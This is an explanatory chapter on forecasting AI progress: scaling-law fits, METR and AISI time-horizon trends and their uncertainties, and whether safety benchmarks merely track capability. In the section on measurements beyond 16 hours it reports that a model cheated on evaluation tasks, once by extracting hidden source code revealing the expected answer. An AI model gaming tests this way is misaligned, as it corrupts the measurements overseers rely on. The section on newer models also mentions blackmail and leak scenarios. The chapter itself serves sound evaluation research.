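Analysts sometimes judge a scaling law by whether its coefficients stay stable as they add data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured this stability separately from predictive accuracy, using generative tasks, in which a model must write out a solution instead of choosing from a list.

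Their measure, pass-at-k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They fitted the negative logarithm of this rate, P, with three laws:

- **Compute:** −log P = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α), where C is training compute.
- **Size and data:** −log P = E₀ + N₀·N^(−β) + D₀·D^(−γ), with N and D as in the Chinchilla law.
- **Reference likelihood:** −log P = E₀ + K₀·(−log G)^κ, where G is the average probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's own written solutions.

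Each law has its own E₀, and all the coefficients depend on k. The models were checkpoints from Pythia, a family with eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They were tested on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The team fitted each law to checkpoints below a compute limit, used it to predict the performance of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, and then repeated this with higher limits.

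On GSM8K, the coefficients of the first two laws stabilized only when the fit included models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The reference-likelihood law's coefficients were already stable when the fit used only models with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. The three laws still predicted the target about equally well, though the compute law was slightly worse for small k and the reference-likelihood law slightly worse for large k.

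The full fits also show that laws with different coefficients can give similar predictions. For a single attempt on GSM8K, E₀ is about 2 in the compute law and 3.87 in the size-and-data law. If the logarithms are natural, unlimited compute would raise the success rate to at most e^(−2), or 14%, under the first law and 2% under the second. As with the near-optimal fits of the Chinchilla law, the curves agree near the data, but their limits differ by a factor of six.

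A close overall fit also did not guarantee accuracy at the highest compute. The size-and-data law fit the whole set of checkpoints more closely than the compute law did, but its error on the checkpoint trained with the most compute was comparatively large.

The reference-likelihood law's advantage did not carry over to MATH. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of compute each exponent was stable across.

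| Exponent | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| α, compute | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| β, model size | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| γ, training data | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 |
| κ, reference likelihood | about 5 | 2 |

Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why the order changes. The reference-likelihood law also requires the target model's G, which nobody can measure until the model is trained. A forecaster would first have to predict G from compute, which would add error.

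Stable coefficients are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good prediction. They matter for interpreting an exponent or extrapolating far beyond the data, where differences between the coefficients no longer cancel. For a nearby target, a hold-out test measures the relevant error directly. This test used checkpoints from only one family and had only one target model, so it cannot show how the three laws would compare on a different family.

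### Which training runs improve a fit

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) asked what data a forecaster should collect. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 models from over 40 families, each time leaving out the largest models and predicting their loss. A forecast of benchmark scores would add the error from converting loss to scores.

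Models close in size to the target gave the best predictions, all else being equal. But loss can vary by up to 3.5% between random seeds of the same architecture, so several small models were sometimes more useful than one larger model. Including checkpoints from partway through training greatly improved the fits, provided that they excluded roughly the first 10% of each run.

The advice about checkpoints is less well supported than the rest. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of fitting methods, found that including them sometimes stabilises a fit, but that the effect is unreliable and depends on other choices. One plausible reason is that checkpoints from one run are correlated, like models from one family. A half-trained model also differs from one that completed its training on half as much text.

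Choshen and colleagues consider about 4% the lowest error a forecaster can typically expect. That is accurate enough to compare some design choices, since published changes to training often change the loss by more than that. But it is a large error for forecasting progress, because on the refitted Chinchilla curve, reaching a loss 4% below Chinchilla's would take about 50 times as much compute.

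They also tested whether a new model family needs its own scaling law. The coefficients differed greatly between families, but reusing an estimate of the effect of model size from earlier work was sometimes enough. With checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1%. The same approach failed for OPT, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when the largest fitted model had 8.7 billion parameters, by 25% with 13 billion and by 15% with 30 billion. By comparison, assuming that a large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18% across the study.

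### A neural network in place of a formula

If tasks follow many different curves, a neural network could learn the shapes from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets. NeuNeu uses a model's accuracy on a task during the first 20% of training, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 pieces of text, to predict its accuracy for the rest of the run.

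Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, which fit one S-curve per task from average loss to accuracy. The held-out runs included new random seeds, models trained on C4 (which the team had kept out of NeuNeu's training data), five Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different architecture. When the team also withheld 13 tasks, NeuNeu still had a lower error on those tasks than logistic laws fitted to them.

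The two methods used different information. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but the law applied the same curve to every run. NeuNeu used the early accuracies of the run it was predicting, and a version of the network that used only those accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about where a particular model started, and a logistic curve adjusted to the same early accuracies would have been a closer comparison.

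That adjustment would matter most for new model families. On Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, the logistic law's error was about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar models. Overall, NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true accuracies, close to the intended share. Given two runs after 20% of training, it picked the one that finished better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. A developer could use such forecasts to stop a weak run early, but not to predict a future model before its training starts.

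## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by the time a skilled human needs to complete them. This unit has a much wider range than a percentage score, which cannot rise above 100 and means little to anyone who doesn't know the test. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results gives it a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works much faster than a human.

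A forecast based on time horizons requires two fits. The first estimates a model's horizon from its successes and failures, and the second draws a trend line through the horizons of successive models.

### From task results to a doubling time

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a human about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody has attempted or completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

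Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight. The first fit is a logistic curve,

p = sigmoid(β·(log h − log t)),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make each model's results most probable. With h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 and natural logarithms, the curve predicts 82% success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), which here is about 1.2 hours.

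The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons:

log₂ h = a + (release date)/T.

Release date is the only predictor, so the doubling time T combines the effects of everything that changed over the same years, including compute, training methods and developers' growing focus on programming. The line does not separate these effects, and it predicts well only if their combined effect continues at the same rate.

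### Shared tasks and related models

All models face the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons, just as it raises benchmark scores. But the error differs between models, because a model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks near the length at which the model starts to fail. Errors in the long tasks therefore mostly affect recent models, which changes the slope of the trend line.

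Changing the test suite changed the estimated trend. METR (2026) kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, many of them in revised form, and added 73. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although most of the tasks and models were the same.

The tasks also fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and a model that solves one task in a family can probably solve others. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks thus counts as much as four unrelated ones, which is the right weight if results within the family correlate at 0.2. METR calculates error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each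 task. Extra attempts add little information because a model often gets the same result each time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Finally, the models are related. The seven models with both old and new values in the January table all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. If both companies adopt the same training method in the same year, the trend's slope may change once, and several later models will reflect that same change. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute.

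### Three windows, three forecasts

The doubling time depends strongly on the year the fit starts. METR published one estimate for each of three windows, all ending with the same recent models. The forecasts in the table start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and multiply by 2^(days/T), where T is the doubling time in days. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time T | Growth in one year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
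|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two. The forecasts are not independent, because each longer window contains the shorter ones. A longer window includes more models, but it is less relevant because it gives more weight to old training methods.

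METR reports a 95% interval for T of 107 to 161 days for the window since 2023, which gives a one-year forecast of 26 to 57 hours. The point forecasts from the other two windows both fall outside that range. The interval comes from resampling tasks and attempts, so it measures how much T might change with a different set of tasks. It leaves out the choice of window, the choice of models, errors in the task lengths, the possibility that growth stops being exponential, and uncertainty about the starting point. Opus 4.5's own interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would give the middle forecast a range of 20 to 84 hours.

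Estimates from short windows can change quickly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones.

### How the curve changes recent horizons

METR wrote its March note after finding a mistake in the first fit. The software penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model solves most of the suite, so its horizon lies near the upper end of the data, where a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The January figures above predate the correction.

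The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. As an experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The table shows how this and other choices affect Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when METR wrote the note.

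| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The fit that uses the same slope for every model is the best candidate to replace the standard fit. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it, this fit had the lowest error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

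About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell much more, almost entirely because of the removal of the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

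Task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To adjust for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolates beyond the data, and METR cannot rule out any correction from no change to a 60% reduction in the horizon.

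According to METR, the reasonable alternatives mostly give results within the published intervals, and the choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives lower the newest models' horizons more than older models', which suggests that the doubling time is longer than in the January table.

Such errors affect trends measured over longer periods less. The trend from 2019 to late 2025 covers about 12 doublings. If the newest horizons were overestimated by a factor of two, correcting them would remove one doubling and lengthen the doubling time by about 9%, based on the trend's endpoints alone. The same correction would lengthen the doubling time by about 15% for the trend since 2024, which covers about eight doublings.

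### Measurements beyond 16 hours

The suite has little data on long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. The Decoder reports that five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and according to METR's March note, none takes more than 30 hours. If a model solved every task, raising h would always improve the fit, so there would be no finite estimate of h.

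METR calls time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model in that range. METR added it to its chart in May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and encountered a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how the analyst counts these attempts:

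- As failures, which is METR's standard method, they give 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data.
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Seven months after Opus 4.5, the three trends in the January table imply horizons of about 11, 17 and 28 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol either matches the slowest trend or far exceeds the fastest, depending on which number is used. The result for Opus 4.6 is also ambiguous. METR measured it less than three months after Opus 4.5, when even the fastest trend implied under 11 hours. Its horizon was 12 hours on all tasks, which is above the fastest trend, but 7.2 hours on private tasks, which is close to the slowest.

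METR has since turned to other tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Its next broad update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the new plot. The plot includes tasks that should take humans far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

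The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their lengths are estimates, which are the noisier of the two kinds of measurement in the March note. The judgment tasks raise a separate question, because progress on work that a computer can check may not carry over to work that it cannot.

### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same approach to hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% time horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI has human completion times for over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

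In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

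AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the trend. This check cannot detect an error shared by all the models, or predict a change in the next models. The earlier 8-month estimate lies well outside this range, as do the rates suggested by the two newer models.

The cyber suite also has a low ceiling. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. With the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what models can do with more tokens, and newer models benefit most from a larger budget.

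AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. The agreement shows that the growth is not limited to one set of tasks. But the two organisations test many of the same developers' models, so a shared change in training would affect both trends.

### The long-run pace and exact dates

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, argues in a January note for METR (2026) that the long-run slope matters more than any model's exact horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in individual lengths have little effect on a trend that covers the whole range. For example, the slope barely changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He also reports a colleague's objection that most long tasks have no measured human completion times, so a systematic error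 in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The evidence also supports the exponential form. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the time horizon much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-curve because the growth shows no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The ceiling is as poorly determined as the loss floor in a scaling law fitted to small models.

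Later results are a rough hold-out test of the long-run trend. METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. That rate implied 2.4-fold growth over the next nine months, but according to Kwa the leading horizon grew about sixfold, which would have taken 18 months on the original trend. The forecast was right that horizons would grow and that doublings would take months rather than years, but it was far too slow. An extrapolation of the original trend predicted a 167-hour horizon in 2030, well after all three dates in the table above.

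The pace can also change for reasons that earlier data don't reflect. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

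Outsiders cannot fully check that explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the explanation is right, a line fitted to models from before October 2025 would be too shallow for later models.

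Small changes in the assumed acceleration can have large effects on forecast dates. Kwa cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter moves the forecast arrival of an AI system that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and existing horizons provide little evidence about the parameter's value.

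A date projected for software tasks also does not apply directly to other work. METR found similar growth rates in several fields but very different time horizons, and according to Kwa's note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At one doubling every 131 days, visual computer use would reach a given horizon about two years after software.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a stronger objection, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short window, and the fast trends he criticises have the same weakness. But the gap in task length is plausible, because METR's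 tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most research depends on prior context and has results that are harder to judge.

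## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

The forecasts so far concern what AI models will be able to do. Forecasting how safely they will behave requires a safety metric, but scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this correlation in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

### From capability scores to correlations

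The main analysis covers 26 open chat models, which developers have trained further for conversation. It has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, WinoGrande and GSM8K, and standardise each benchmark.
2. Calculate the first principal component of these scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' method. A model's value on it is its capability score. This component captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models.
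3. Orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculate its rank correlation with the capability score.

Ren and colleagues repeated the third step with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models. They report correlations as percentages, so their 78.7% for MT-Bench appears here as 0.787.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
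|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.314 | −0.152 |
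| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 | −0.911 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capability score itself at 0.83 on average, which is a fairer comparison. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with that score almost as strongly, so they rank these models much as another capability test would. Models that know more get lower safety scores on WMDP because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed.

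The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of safety property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, reversed so that higher meant better, and it correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU. Root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.201. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. This term is 0.09 for a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and 0.24 for one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better Brier score.

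### What 26 models can show

Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r. It converts r to z = ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. For MT-Bench, z is 1.06 and the standard error is 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.47 for z, which corresponds to 0.57 to 0.90 for the correlation.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from 0.01 to 0.68. A benchmark just below the cutoff may therefore track capability about as closely as one well above it. For human jailbreaks, the interval is −0.63 to 0.08, so the data do not show whether more capable models resist them worse or about equally well. These intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations because the method used to calculate them assumes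 ordinary correlations of normally distributed scores.

The intervals widen further because many of the models belong to the same families. Eight of the 26 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and the other 18 come from seven developers. How much the intervals widen depends on whether models in the same family are alike in both capability and safety, as in the earlier formula for slopes. When the models are grouped into nine families, their published capability scores correlate at only about 0.2 within families, because most families include both small and large models. If safety scores correlate at 0.6 within families, the 26 models provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The interval for MT-Bench then becomes 0.52 to 0.91, and the interval for a correlation of 0.40 becomes −0.07 to 0.72.

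The sample is therefore large enough to distinguish MT-Bench's correlation from WMDP's, but too small to rank the benchmarks in between. All the correlations also come from the same models, so an unusual sample would distort many of them at once.

### Capability, compute and cause

Regressing a safety score on both capability and compute would give an unstable estimate of whether compute improves the score beyond its effect on capability, because the two predictors are nearly collinear. Their rank correlation was 0.965 among the 27 base models in the study. If it is the same for the chat models, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.965²), or about 14.5.

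The MT-Bench correlations show the effect. With all variables converted to standardised ranks, the fitted coefficients are 0.25 for capability and 0.56 for compute, and with 21 models each has a standard error of about 0.54. If the correlation with capability were 0.81 instead of 0.787, the coefficients would be 0.58 and 0.24. This small change reverses which predictor appears more important, while the sum of the coefficients stays near 0.81. Separating the two predictors would require models trained with similar compute that differ greatly in capability.

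Even a precise correlation with capability would not show that capability makes models safer. A commenter called shash42 raised this objection on the LessWrong post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarised the study. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may also have done more safety work. If developers later removed dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could become positive. An analyst could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

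In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on which capability benchmarks and models are used. The team did not claim that the correlations would persist for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. He defended the correlations as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models grow, and suggested that the method works best among models trained with similar techniques.

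The study's own results support this caution. Ren and colleagues write that using base models generally changes their findings little, but some individual correlations change a lot. For resistance to human jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On the ambiguous questions of BBQ, a test of social bias, it was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. The two samples are almost the same models before and after conversational training, so the training probably caused much of the difference. A forecast based on such a correlation therefore depends on developers continuing to train models in the same way.

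### Newer models

The 26 chat models date from 2023 and early 2024. In a separate comparison, Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was clearly more capable than any of them, and today's models are several generations newer.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the closest repeat on newer models. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. In one of the four, R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, while the success rate on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. Both metrics were computed from the same answers, so here too, whether the benchmark seemed to track capability depended on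 the metric.

The correlation of 0.16 in the full sample was 0.85 among the first nine models. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.97 for those nine, which excludes 0.16, so they were probably not representative of the full sample. An apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful agent tasks also disappeared as models were added, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Removing one developer's models from the 18 gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer.

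The mixture of positive and negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found persists in newer models. Among 21 of these models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

Other recent results depend on how the analyst measures capability and groups the data. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily AI agents behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It treats this rating as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues classified an earlier version of the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed much more unsafe behaviour than Claude 4 Sonnet, although both are highly rated.

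*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU scores were associated with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). After the analysts subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation therefore came from average differences between models and between languages. A model that was unusually good at MMLU in one language was not unusually safe in that language. The 100 pairs provide much less evidence about the link between capability and safety than 100 independent models would.

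### Scoring safety one question at a time

A correlation with capability does not show whether the safety benchmarks measure the same thing as each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using eight benchmarks and 192 models, from small open models to recent commercial ones such as xAI's Grok 4.3.

They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the two-parameter item response model, which psychologists use for human tests:

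P(safe answer) = sigmoid(a·(θ − b)).

This is the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Discrimination corresponds to a benchmark's slope in the index. An answer counts as safe if the benchmark rewards it.

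The method can rank models whose percentage scores are nearly equal. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This ranking depends on few answers, since a model that scores 95.7% fails on 43 prompts and one that scores 99.9% fails on one.

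Estimating discrimination is difficult because there are far more questions than models. If a question happens to divide the models perfectly, so that all those above some ability pass and those below fail, raising the discrimination parameter *a* always improves the fit, and no finite value is best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regularised the fit with prior distributions, which penalise extreme values.

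They tested the effect with a split-half check:

1. Divide the models at random into two halves and fit the item response model to each half separately.
2. Select the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half.
3. Measure how much of that discrimination the same questions retain in the second half, and average the result over ten random splits.

Without regularisation, the top 25 questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar test, because choosing the highest estimates mostly selected questions that looked informative by chance. With regularisation, the top 25 kept 68% and 76%.

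This improvement partly follows from the method. A prior pulls both halves' estimates towards the same typical value, and an extremely strong prior would give every question equal discrimination, making retention 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly corrected extreme values. The random halves also share model families. Qwen alone accounts for 36 of the 192 models, so a stable result does not show that the same questions would distinguish between a new developer's models.

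### Two or three kinds of safety

The second stage used the 134 models with a valid score on every question. Each model had eight estimated abilities, one per benchmark, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of latent factors underlying these abilities.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual threshold, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. The three factors are:

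- **Refusal strictness.** Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench score high on this factor. They tend to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** This factor combines AdvBench with a test of health-related requests, and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

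The evidence against a single safety factor is strong, but the third factor is less certain. One version of the test that compares eigenvalues with those of random data kept three factors, and another kept two. In a separate fit to the individual answers, two factors also scored better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, although adding a third improved predictions for models left out of the fit. The authors say they cannot clearly decide between two and three. The factor names are also uncertain, because two sets of harmful requests fall outside the refusal factor.

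The clearest finding is that, in this sample, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, are between −0.67 and −0.77.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relation among 21 open models. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. The correlation was −0.03, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.46 to 0.41. A trade-off as strong as the one Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found would give about −0.7, well outside that interval.

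The benchmarks and scoring methods differed, so the sample of models may not explain the whole disagreement. But the models in this audit clearly behaved differently. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 0.3% and 29.7%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both measures, with 40.7% and 11.7%. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that behaviour varied less within model families than between them, so the correlation depends strongly on which families an analyst includes.

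### Forecasts of an average safety score

An average can look unusually predictable when its two parts tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose a safety score is the mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. If the two shares have the same standard deviation across models and correlate at −0.7, the standard deviation of the score is only √((1 − 0.7)/2), or 39%, of that of each share. A trend line fitted to the score would therefore have small residuals and narrow error bars.

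A forecast from that line could predict the average correctly and still miss an important change in the models' behavior. If the next models refuse 85% of harmful requests instead of 70%, but answer only 70% of harmless ones instead of 85%, the average stays at 77.5%. The models would be much stricter, which might be an improvement for some uses and a serious problem for others.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging stops the cancellation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from 25 questions, and the rank correlation between the estimate and the full average rose from 0.79 to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a higher value no longer means a better model. A forecaster who cares about both kinds of error needs to forecast them separately.

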